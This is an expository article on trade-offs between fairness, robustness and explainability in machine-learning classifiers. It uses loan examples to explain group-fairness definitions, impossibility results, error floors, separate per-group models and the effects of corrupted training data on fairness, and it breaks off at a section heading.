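# Trade-offs between fairness, robustness and explainability in machine learning

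## What fairness, robustness and explainability mean for a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" or scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use classifiers to make or support decisions about people, and many of those people want more than a low error rate. They want a classifier to treat groups such as men and women equally (fairness) and to keep working when its inputs are noisy or someone tampers with them (robustness). They also want to understand why it gave a particular answer (explainability). *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) considers these goals alongside privacy and estimates of uncertainty, and reports for every pair at least one case in which a method that serves one goal damages the other. Whether such damage is inevitable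 depends a good deal on definitions, because researchers use each of the three terms in several senses.

### A classifier for loans

Suppose a bank is deciding on loan applications. For each applicant, it has a list of features X, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and it may also know a protected attribute A, such as sex or race. It must choose a decision D, which is 1 to approve and 0 to refuse, before it can learn Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default.

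The training data record the features and loan outcomes of past borrowers. A learning method searches a set of candidate models, called the hypothesis class, for the one with the smallest total penalty for mistakes on those records. Linear classifiers form one such class. Each computes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a cut-off. Neural networks form a much larger class.

The finished classifier's error is the probability of a wrong decision on a new applicant, P(D ≠ Y). A false positive is a loan given to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a loan refused to someone who would have repaid. The true positive rate is the share of repayers the bank approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves.

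Some error remains whatever the bank does, because applicants with identical records do not all behave alike. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the most accurate rule approves an applicant whenever η, the probability that an applicant with that record repays, is at least 1/2. The error of this rule, called the Bayes error, is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η. If 70% of the applicants with a certain record repay, the best rule approves all of them and is wrong about the 30% who don't. The same reasoning applied to a single group gives its error floor, the lowest error on that group that any model, or any model in a given hypothesis class, can reach.

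### Group fairness

Group fairness means equality of some statistic of the decisions across groups, and the competing definitions differ in which statistic they equalize. Demographic parity holds when each group receives loans at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

This formula does not include repayment. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that this is a serious flaw. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving people likely to repay in one group and people unlikely to repay in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. This can happen without any ill will if the bank has few records of one group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly. However, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fairness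 Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that a measure that does not use outcomes is attractive when the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, for instance when the training data consist of past approvals by prejudiced loan officers.

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare like with like. Equal opportunity holds when people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

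Equalized odds holds when the same is true of repayers and also of defaulters:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect predictor satisfies both. For lending, Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false negative rates, which amounts to equal opportunity, so that deserving applicants from one group are not refused more often than those from another. For pretrial detention, they suggest equal false positive rates, arguing that it is worse to jail the innocent than to release the guilty.

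Accuracy parity holds when the error rate is the same in each group:

P(D ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(D ≠ Y | A = 1)

Accuracy parity can hold even when the classifier makes different kinds of mistakes in each group. Suppose the bank makes ten mistakes per hundred applicants in both groups, but in one group all ten are refusals of people who would have repaid, and in the other all ten are loans to people who default. Accuracy is equal, but people in the first group would consider this unfair because only their group is wrongly refused loans.

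The choice among these definitions also affects the bank's profit. Hardt and colleagues applied them to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, for a lender who profits from any applicant with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the greatest possible profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose scores were least informative. The calculation counted default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on a new loan, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

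Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers report how far a classifier falls short of it. Most use the difference between the groups' rates. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) argues for the ratio instead, because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when errors are rare. If the error rates are 1% for one group and 2% for another, the difference is only one percentage point, but the second group is misclassified twice as often.

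Neither measure shows how a classifier reached equality. A bank can close a gap in true positive rates by approving more repayers in the worse-served group or by turning away repayers in the better-served one, which is called levelling down. A gap between groups of people is also easily confused with a class-wise gap, which is a difference in error between output categories. An image classifier that recognizes cars better than cats has a class-wise gap, but that gap is not unfair to any group of people.

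### Robustness

*Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, a 2024 paper on survey production, notes that research communities understand robustness in ways that "overlap only a little". At least three meanings matter for trade-offs with fairness.

Much of the machine-learning literature has in mind small worst-case changes to an input after training has finished. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives the example of a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly, so that a vehicle's classifier takes it for a speed-limit sign. In the bank's case, an applicant might move a little money between accounts before applying. Clean error is error on unaltered inputs. Robust error counts an applicant as a mistake if any permitted alteration would produce a wrong decision:

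robust error = P(some x′ within distance ε of X receives a decision other than Y)

Robust error is never lower than clean error, because the permitted alterations include leaving the input unchanged. Cresswell describes adversarial training, the usual defence. At each step, an algorithm searches near the training inputs for the alterations that most worsen the model's predictions, and the model then trains on the altered inputs.

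Corrupted data are a different problem because the damage happens before or during training. Some records are wrong through mistake, bias or sabotage. For example, a clerk may have entered repaid loans as defaults, or done so more often for one group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes evasion, in which the adversary searches around a single input to a fixed classifier, from poisoning, in which the adversary attacks the learning algorithm through its training sample.

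The population may also change without an attack. A bank that trained its classifier on city customers may open branches in farming country, or a recession may begin. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as the capacity to keep reliable predictive performance under specified changes in the input data, which covers both attacks and natural shifts like these. Robustness therefore depends on which changes are specified. A classifier that withstands every small edit to an application form may still fail in a recession, and a proof that fairness conflicts with one kind of robustness does not establish whether it conflicts with the others.

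### Explainability

A bank that wants to explain its decisions can use a model with few enough variables or rules that people can read it directly, such as a shallow decision tree or a small linear model. For example, the rule "Approve if income exceeds 30,000 and the applicant has missed no payment in two years" is both the model and the explanation.

Alternatively, the bank keeps a complex model and adds a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Cresswell's example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a linear model with few variables to the complex model's behaviour for applicants similar to the one in question. It reports the linear model's weights as the importance of each feature. The explanation can be wrong. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the complex model does, and fidelity is low if, for example, the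 explanation attributes the decision to an applicant's debts when the postcode determined it.

Simple models and post hoc explanations therefore involve different trade-offs. A simple model restricts the hypothesis class, so its decisions may be less accurate or less fair. A post hoc explanation does not change the decisions, but it may have higher fidelity for one group than for another, or make an unfair model look fair.

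### The Pareto frontier

Every possible classifier can be plotted as a point on a chart, with error on one axis and unfairness on the other. Many are bad choices because another classifier does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The rest form the Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. A bank whose classifier is not on the frontier can increase fairness without increasing error, but once it reaches the frontier, any further gain in fairness means more error.

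Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, derived the frontier for yes-or-no decisions such as loans, over all possible decision rules. The rules on the frontier apply a separate cut-off to each group's probability of repayment. The frontier's position depends on the population, the decision-maker's gains and losses, and the measure of fairness, not on how the classifier is built. Under some fairness measures that account for a decision's effect on the person, the frontier includes rules that approve applicants who are less likely to repay over those who are more likely to. Wilms and Heitz also note that earlier studies traced the frontier only within restricted sets of rules, such as neural networks or logistic regression. A court cannot use such a curve to determine whether a bank had a less discriminatory alternative.

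### What "unavoidable" can mean

In a presentation on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology website, Apostol Vassilev lists the attributes of trustworthy AI and states that it is impossible to maximize them all at once. His examples are the trade-offs between adversarial robustness and accuracy, and between adversarial robustness and explainability. Such claims are common, and they can have four meanings, some much stronger than others.

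A conflict may be unavoidable for any classifier, given the recorded variables. It may be unavoidable only within one hypothesis class, so that some neural network avoids a conflict that every linear classifier faces. It may be unavoidable with the available data, because the bank has too few records of one group to learn that group's pattern, even though a good model exists. Or researchers may have found the conflict with every method they have tried so far, in which case a better method might still avoid it.

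Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a way to tell most of these apart. They split the error on each group into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule makes. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error that arises because the learning method's typical prediction differs from the best one, often because the hypothesis class is too rigid. Variance is error that depends on which records happened to be in the training data. The gap in error between two groups can be split into the same three parts. A more flexible class reduces the bias part, more records reduce the variance part, and new variables reduce the noise part. Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in noise, no model can close the gap in expectation without new information or a deliberate increase in bias or variance.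 This limit depends on what the bank measures, so adding a variable that predicts repayment well in the noisier group changes it.

A trade-off seen only in existing methods deserves suspicion. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derived a mathematical bound on how much predictive information a classifier's inputs can keep at a given level of unfairness, then tested three established methods for making inputs fair on data about income and reoffending. Most of the results fell well short of the bound, while a small optimization program that set randomized cut-offs for each group stayed close to it over much of its range. Anyone who knew only the three older methods would have overestimated how much predictive information must be lost to make inputs fair.

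In all four senses, "unattainable" means unattainable together with useful accuracy. A bank that refuses every applicant satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, since every rate in the formulas is zero. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about any constant answer. The bank's decision is also robust, because no change to an application can alter it, and explainable in one sentence. Accuracy parity is a partial exception. Refusing everyone is wrong about every repayer, so the error rates differ if the groups contain different shares of repayers. Deciding by coin toss makes them equal, at 50% in each group.

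### Conflicts between fairness definitions

Definitions of fairness can also conflict with each other. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the base rate (the share who would repay) is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. The bank's classifier satisfies equalized odds because it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
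| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| Repayers approved | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 160 |
| All approvals | 500 | 320 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 80% | 50% |

Accuracy parity also holds, with 200 mistakes in each group. But 80% of approvals are correct in Group 0, compared with 50% in Group 1. Demographic parity also fails, because the classifier approves 50% of Group 0 and 32% of Group 1.

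Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind this. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its approvals that are right. Wrong approvals make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group and right ones TPR × p, and their ratio has to equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranged:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

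If p differs between groups, the groups cannot have the same PPV, TPR and FPR, except in extreme cases such as perfect prediction. For 80% of Group 1's approvals to be correct while the bank still approves 80% of that group's repayers, the bank would have to cut the group's false positive rate from 20% to 5%. A defaulter in Group 0 would then be four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in Group 1.

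Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended among the 6,150 in Chouldechova's data. When base rates differ that much, a label that is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

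Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They require calibration, meaning for example that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. They also require that the average score of people with the same outcome be equal across groups. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so the trade-off is unavoidable in the strongest of the four senses.

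How much room is left if near-equality will do? Kleinberg and colleagues show that conditions which hold approximately still force the data towards one of the two special cases, but their theorem leaves some slack at any fixed tolerance. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, exploit it: after a slight relaxation they find a large set of models that satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria. For demographic parity and equalized odds, the bound of Matsui Smola and Smola puts a number on the slack. The gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least

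(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

In the loan example, the gap in approval rates is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points (50% versus 32%). With the COMPAS base rates and the same TPR and FPR, the gap would be about 7 points. A more accurate classifier widens this gap, whereas the conflict between calibration and equal error rates disappears at perfect prediction.

A designer can sometimes avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by applying each requirement to a different output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration for the scores and equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them, so the impossibility proof for a single output no longer applies.

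This conflict is between definitions of fairness, not between fairness and another goal. It follows mathematically from unequal base rates, so a bank cannot avoid it by accepting a more complex model or less resistance to tampering. The bank has to choose which kind of equality it wants. Whether that choice reduces accuracy, robustness or explainability can depend on the definition.

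## Proofs about limited models, uncertain outcomes and small samples

A bank that has settled on one definition of fairness may still have to give up accuracy to satisfy it, because outcomes are harder to predict for some groups than for others. Than's *No-Free-Fairness* proves three theorems about this trade-off, covering outcomes that no rule can fully predict, hypothesis classes that cannot fit a group, and learning from a limited number of records. All three assume the recorded outcomes are correct, so they don't cover the further damage that altered training records can do.

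### The price of equal error rates

Suppose a group makes up a share s of all applicants, and the classifier's error on that group is e. Let r be the error on everyone else divided by e. Accuracy parity means r = 1, while r = 1/4 means that everyone else has a quarter of the group's error. Overall error is the average of the two error rates, weighted by size:

overall error = s × e + (1 − s) × r × e = e × [s + (1 − s) × r]

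If the group has an error floor f, then e cannot be lower than f, and so

overall error ≥ f × [s + (1 − s) × r]

When r = 1, the bracket equals 1, so a bank that equalizes error rates must have an overall error of at least f. Than's published inequality is somewhat weaker because the proof drops some or all of the group's contribution to the total.

In this example, a group makes up 20% of applicants. The bank can't get the group's error rate below 20%, but it can get everyone else's down to 5%. The table shows what happens as the bank moves towards equal error rates while the group's rate stays at 20%.

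| Error for everyone else | Ratio r | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 16% | 0.8 | 16.8% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |

The lowest possible overall error is 8%, but equal error rates across groups raise it to at least 20%. The whole increase comes from levelling down, since the disadvantaged group's error is 20% in every row. The increase is larger when the disadvantaged group is smaller, because more people have to be made worse off to match it. If the group made up 1% of applicants, the lowest overall error would be about 5.2%, and equal error rates would still raise it to 20%.

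A training method can produce this outcome without anyone intending it. Many methods add a penalty for unequal errors to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, analyse one such quantity, in which e₁ and e₂ are the errors on two groups and λ is the weight on fairness:

(1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|

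Dwork and colleagues prove that the algorithm can gain from making one group's predictions worse only if λ is above 1/2. In the example above, with the disadvantaged group at 20% and everyone else at x, the formula reduces to 0.2 + (1 − 2λ)x. The algorithm therefore keeps x at 5% if λ is below 1/2, but raises it to 20%, closing the gap, if λ is above 1/2. They compare this to a teacher who closes a gap between two groups of students by deliberately misteaching the stronger one.

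Than's theorems apply the inequality to two kinds of floor. The first comes from the hypothesis class, and a richer class can lower it. A bank can create this kind of floor by insisting on a model simple enough to read. The second comes from uncertain outcomes, and only new variables can lower it.

When outcomes are uncertain, overall performance conflicts with equality between groups only if the lowest achievable error differs between them. Than concludes that a decision-maker must trade one against the other whenever outcomes are uncertain, which is too strong for groups such as men and women. If outcomes are equally uncertain for both, the most accurate rule might have 20% error in each, achieving equality without lowering overall performance. Than's theorem allows the "group" to be any set of applicants, including those who are hardest to predict, and the lowest achievable error for that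 set will usually differ from that for the other applicants. Whether it differs between men and women depends on the data.

### A conflict without a floor

Two groups can also conflict when the bank could predict repayment perfectly within each group. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between −1 and 2 in both groups. In group A, which makes up 80% of applicants, everyone with a score above 0 repays and everyone below 0 defaults. In group B, the dividing line is 1. The bank approves everyone above a single cut-off that applies to both groups.

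| Cut-off | Error in group A | Error in group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| 0 for A, 1 for B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With one cut-off for both groups, the lowest overall error is 6.7%, and parity raises it to 16.7%. Each group could be classified without error, but the two need different cut-offs. Unlike in the previous example, parity helps the worse-served group, halving its error, but it raises group A's error from zero.

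A more flexible model would not help if it used only the score. A third of each group scores between 0 and 1, and for those people any decision that is right in group A is wrong in group B, so the two error rates add up to at least 33.3 points. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, prove a general version of this limit for classifiers that do not use group membership. Such classifiers lose the most accuracy when people with the same features have different outcomes in the two groups and the features have similar distributions. If the distributions barely overlap, a flexible model can in effect apply a different rule to each group without using group membership. Neither more records nor a different hypothesis class removes the limit.

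### Separate models for each group

One remedy is to let the classifier use group membership. In the example above, adding membership to a linear model as another variable would be enough, since this shifts the cut-off. It may not be enough if the groups differ in other ways. Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a high value of some feature predicts a positive outcome in one group and a negative outcome in the other. A linear model gives the feature the same weight for everybody, so it cannot do better than chance in both groups at once, even if it includes group membership as a variable.

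Dwork and colleagues propose decoupled classifiers, an approach that trains a separate model for each group and chooses the combination that best meets a stated goal for accuracy and fairness. They define the cost of coupling as the most that the best single model can fall short of the best set of separate models in any population. For linear classifiers, this is at least 25 percentage points. The proof uses two groups and one yes-no feature, which form four equally common types of people. The outcome is positive for people with the feature in one group and for people without it in the other. Separate linear models classify all four types correctly, but any single linear model misclassifies at least one type, which is a quarter of the population. The same bound holds for decision trees of limited size. Because this is a worst case, a bank cannot use it to estimate how much it would gain from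 separate models.

A model that includes group variables only as separate terms can be less accurate for some groups than a model that omits them. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, with and without their sex and age group. Adding the two variables cut overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Women under 30 benefited most, with error falling from 38.1% to 26.8%. But error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These are training errors, but the same pattern appeared on test data. A model of this kind can add one amount for being young and another for being female, but it cannot represent a risk specific to young women. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose checking that each group does at least as well as it would under a model without the group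 variables, and at least as well as it would with another group's predictions. If a group fails the check, the developer can give it the better predictions, which improves accuracy without making any group worse off.

Fully separate models avoid that problem but leave each model with fewer records. Wang and colleagues show that splitting never harms any group when data is unlimited. With limited data, a small group's model may fit chance patterns in its sample. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's records. Dwork and colleagues address this by training each group's model on everyone's records, with less weight on records from outside the group. The more records a group has, the less weight the outside records need, and a large enough group doesn't need them at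 all. On several dozen public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-no feature in place of a protected attribute, the method lowered error more often than it raised it. Separate models trained without outside records did significantly worse than a shared model on a number of the datasets.

Dwork and colleagues also note that some jurisdictions forbid employers to weigh the same attributes differently for different demographic groups. Wang and colleagues contrast hiring with health care, where using a sensitive attribute to improve a diagnosis can be legal and ethical. They also cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lets lenders consider an applicant's age as long as they do so fairly. Group membership can also be difficult to establish, because people may not disclose it, the boundaries of a group may be unclear, and it is hard to know how finely to divide people who belong to several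 groups.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) tries to do without demographic data. A neural network learns to sort people into groups, and each group gets its own logistic regression to make predictions. This may help where a person's other features indicate which model suits them. It could not help in the example with the two cut-offs, because the score contains no information about group membership. The 16.7% limit applies to a bank that is not allowed to ask about group membership or to use the answer, but it disappears if the bank can use one more variable.

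### When outcomes are uncertain

Than notes that other fairness definitions fit the same framework if wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals are counted instead of errors. But the inequality then sets no useful limit, because a bank can reduce wrongful refusals to zero by approving everyone, or wrongful approvals to zero by refusing everyone, so proving a limit on equal opportunity requires a different argument.

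Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that, for some populations, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than giving everybody the same answer. One of their examples, put in terms of loans, has four types of applicant.

| Group | Credit history | Share of all applicants | Share of this type who repay |
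|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | 37.5% | 45% |
| 0 | Long | 12.5% | 75% |
| 1 | Short | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | Long | 25% | 80% |

The most accurate rule refuses only the applicants in the top row and has an error of 31.25%. It approves every repayer in Group 1 but only 36% of the repayers in Group 0. Approving everyone satisfies equal opportunity but raises the error to 35%.

No fair rule has a lower error than that. Refusing the top row saves 3.75 points of error, but it turns away 64% of Group 0's repayers, so the bank would have to turn away 64% of Group 1's as well. Everyone in Group 1 is at least 75% likely to repay, so those refusals add about 17 points. Refusing only part of the top row reduces the saving and the added error in proportion, so the total error still rises. Accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates, would raise the overall error further, to at least 40%, because no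 rule gets Group 0's error below that.

This conflict applies to every classifier, including ones that use group membership or make some decisions at random. It depends on outcomes being uncertain. If the recorded features determined every outcome, the most accurate classifier would make no errors and the conflict would disappear. Pinzón and colleagues give a condition that rules out the extreme case. If each group contains some people who are more likely than not to repay and some who are more likely than not to default, a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and still be more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Group 1 in the table fails this condition because nobody in it is more likely than not to default. Most lenders could expect to find both kinds of applicant in every large group. Even when the condition holds, equal opportunity can still reduce accuracy.

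Uncertainty can also favour one group when it affects both equally. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) study predictions of a number, such as a student's final grade, instead of a yes-no outcome. They assume unlimited data, correct outcomes and the same true relationship between features and outcome in both groups. The only defect is random measurement error in the features, equally large for everyone.

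Measurement error makes the best linear prediction pull everyone towards the overall average, because an unusually high exam score, for example, is partly luck. In one example, the average true value is 1 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller group. The measurement error has a variance of 1, and the fitted line has a slope of 8/11 where the true slope is 1. As a result, the model overestimates the larger group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the smaller one by 0.55. The gap between these average errors is proportional to the difference between the groups' averages. The gap in squared error depends instead on the difference in the groups' variances and, if the model does not use group membership, on their relative sizes.

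Adding group membership corrects both averages but creates another inequality. In the same example, two people with the same true value receive predictions 1.8 apart if they belong to different groups, because the model uses membership to estimate what the noisy feature doesn't show. If the two groups later have the same average, the gap disappears at once in a model that ignores membership, but a model that uses it keeps the old difference until new records outweigh the old ones.

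Khani and Liang tested these predictions by adding noise to data on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the grades of 649 secondary school pupils and the grades of 20,798 law students. When the model did not use group membership, noise widened the gap in average underestimation in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose averages were already similar. More records of the same kind would not help, because the theory assumes an unlimited number. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same feature several times to estimate the noise and correct for it. Their proofs cover only linear relationships.

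### What small samples can and cannot prove

Than's remaining theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists for every applicant and does not restrict the choice of model, so the only obstacle is a shortage of records. The theorem concerns the ratio of everyone else's error to a named group's error. If the group's error is below some threshold c, the ratio uses c instead, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. For any learning method and any number of records n, there is a population in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. Than takes this to mean that even perfectly clean data cannot guarantee fairness.

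The proof constructs a population that is very hard to learn by dividing the people outside the named group into at least 2n equally common types and tossing a coin for each type to decide whether all its members repay or all default. The bank's n records cover at most n types, so at least half the types do not appear in them. The bank can only guess about those types, and on average half its guesses are wrong. Its expected error outside the named group is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The named group's error is at most 1, so dividing by it gives a ratio of at least 1/4.

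A perfectly equal classifier has a ratio of 1, which is above the lower bound of 1/4, so the bound does not show that any disparity exists. A better proof could not raise the bound above 1, because deciding by coin toss gives a ratio of 1 in any population, as long as c is no more than 1/2. Than also links the theorem to the difficulty of learning about small groups, but the hard cases in the proof are the people outside the named group, and the bound is the same whether they make up 1% of applicants or 99%.

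The construction does support the more modest claim that a shortage of records can force a bank to choose between unequal error rates and needlessly poor predictions for one group. Everyone in the named group has the same outcome, so the bank can learn the pattern from a few records and make almost no mistakes in that group. Its expected error for everyone else is at least 25%, so it could equalize the two only by making its predictions for the named group much worse. This argument relies on a population where knowing about one type of person reveals nothing about any other, which is usually not true of real populations.

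Than draws a second conclusion, that strict control of the ratio may require exponentially many records. This rests on a bound on overall error in the worst population:

overall error ≥ (1 − s) × c/4

If c shrinks slowly as records accumulate, for instance as 1/log n, getting the bound down to 1% for a named group of 20% would take about 485 million records. However, c is part of the fairness measure and does not constrain the classifier, so choosing another c does not change the bank's error. The inequality also holds for c = 1, where the worst-case error is 20% or more however many records the bank has, because one can always construct a more complicated population. The exponential number of records therefore results from how c was chosen to shrink, and does not measure how many records fairness requires.

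It matters a lot whether the groups' errors are compared by ratio or by difference. Suppose one group's error falls as 1/n and the other's as 1/n². With 100 records the errors are 1% and 0.01%, and with 1,000 they are 0.1% and 0.0001%. The difference shrinks from about 1 point to 0.1, while the ratio grows from 100 to 1,000. Than acknowledges that earlier work based on differences found much milder data requirements, and introduces c because ratios of tiny errors mean little. The preference for ratios has some support outside machine learning. American employment regulators compare selection rates by their ratio, which should be at least four-fifths, and epidemiologists routinely report relative risk.

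The choice makes little difference to error floors. If d is the gap between the group's error and everyone else's, the same identity gives an overall error of at least f − (1 − s) × d. In the example with the 20% floor, a gap of 15 points allows an overall error as low as 8%, and a gap of zero requires at least 20%, as before.

### Tracing a gap to its source

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into noise, bias and variance, which correspond to the obstacles in Than's three theorems. They argue that a bank should find out which part causes its gap between groups and reduce that part before constraining the model, because this can improve both fairness and accuracy. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies the same kind of split to image classifiers.

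In one of their three case studies, Chen and colleagues found a gap in error between two groups that came almost entirely from a lack of data. They predicted the ratings in 13,244 book reviews from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for those, compared with 0.224 for books by men. They fitted curves to how each error fell as the number of reviews grew. With unlimited data, the curves levelled off at almost the same error, 0.0013 and 0.0011. When they added only reviews of books by women, the error for those books fell well below the error for books by men.

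The income prediction experiment used data from 32,561 people in an American census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The main model, a random forest, missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in these false negative rates by 40%, so a developer who gave up accuracy to close the gap at 1,000 records could have closed part of it with more data instead. But the fitted curves suggested that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain. Logistic regression and decision trees gave similar results, so the choice of model is less likely to be responsible.

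Better variables might help more. Among executives and managers, the classifier missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men, a far wider gap than in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that finer job categories could help.

They reached a similar conclusion when they used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. More records did not seem likely to reduce these errors, so they recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

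The weak point of this approach is estimating noise, which a bank must do to know whether it has reached a floor. For men in the income data, three methods gave upper bounds of 4%, 19% and 29% on the lowest achievable error. No method is guaranteed to find the right value without further assumptions about the data. Bias is easier to compare, because noise is the same for any two models trained on the same variables. If a bank switches to a richer model and allows for variance by retraining on repeated samples, any remaining change in the gap comes from bias. The bank can learn this way that a gap was avoidable, but if the gap remains, another model might still close it.

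## Proofs about corrupted and biased training data

False records can do more harm than missing ones, because the bank uses the same data to learn who repays and to check whether it treats groups equally. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that a small share of false records can force extra unfairness on any learning method, no matter how many records the bank has. Other researchers have proved that a fairness requirement can undo the damage from biased records. These results seem to conflict, but the proofs make different assumptions about how the records went wrong.

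### An adversary among the training records

Konstantinov and Lampert use a worst-case model of corruption called the malicious-noise model. An adversary gains control of each training record with probability α and can replace its features, group and outcome with anything. The adversary knows the population, the learning method and all the other records, but cannot change applications that arrive after training. Few banks face an adversary this well informed, but assuming one is useful because a method that withstands it also withstands honest mistakes and prejudice that affect the same share of records.

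The proof describes two populations that need different models, and an adversary who makes their records look identical. Suppose 5% of applicants belong to Group 0, the adversary controls 1% of the records, and the bank can choose only between Model P and Model Q.

| Type of applicant | Share | In population P | In population Q | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.495% | Group 1, repay | Group 1, repay | Approve | Approve |
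| 2 | 4.495% | Group 0, default | Group 0, default | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.505% | Group 0, repay | Group 1, default | Approve | Refuse |
| 4 | 0.505% | Group 1, default | Group 0, repay | Refuse | Approve |

Each model makes no mistakes in the population it is named after. In the other population, it misclassifies types 3 and 4, which make up 1% of applicants. It approves everyone in Group 1 and nobody in Group 0 there, so the gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points, compared with 89.4 points for the right model.

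In population P, the adversary inserts records that look like they came from population Q: type 3 applicants from Group 1 who defaulted and type 4 applicants from Group 0 who repaid. Out of 100,000 records, about 500 show type 3 applicants from Group 0 repaying and another 500 show type 3 applicants from Group 1 defaulting, and the same happens with type 4. In population Q, the adversary inserts records that look like they came from P, so the bank gets the same mixture. The bank cannot tell which population it is lending to, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong model at least half the time. Collecting more records does not help, because they contain the same mixture.

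If the smaller group makes up a share s of applicants, the wrong model widens the gap in approval rates by

α / [2s(1 − s)(1 − α)]

up to a maximum of 100 points. With 1% of records corrupted, this is 10.6 points for a group of 5%, but only 2 points if the groups are equal in size. For a group of about 0.5%, it reaches the full 100 points. Small groups are vulnerable because the adversary's records are numerous compared with their own.

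In this example even the right model has a huge gap, so the adversary makes an already unequal outcome worse. The corresponding proof for equal opportunity starts from a model that makes no mistakes and has no gap. The gap an adversary can create then depends on how many applicants both belong to the smaller group and repay. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants and half of them would repay, corrupting 1% of the records can create a gap of about 20 points in true positive rates.

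### Unfairness without extra error
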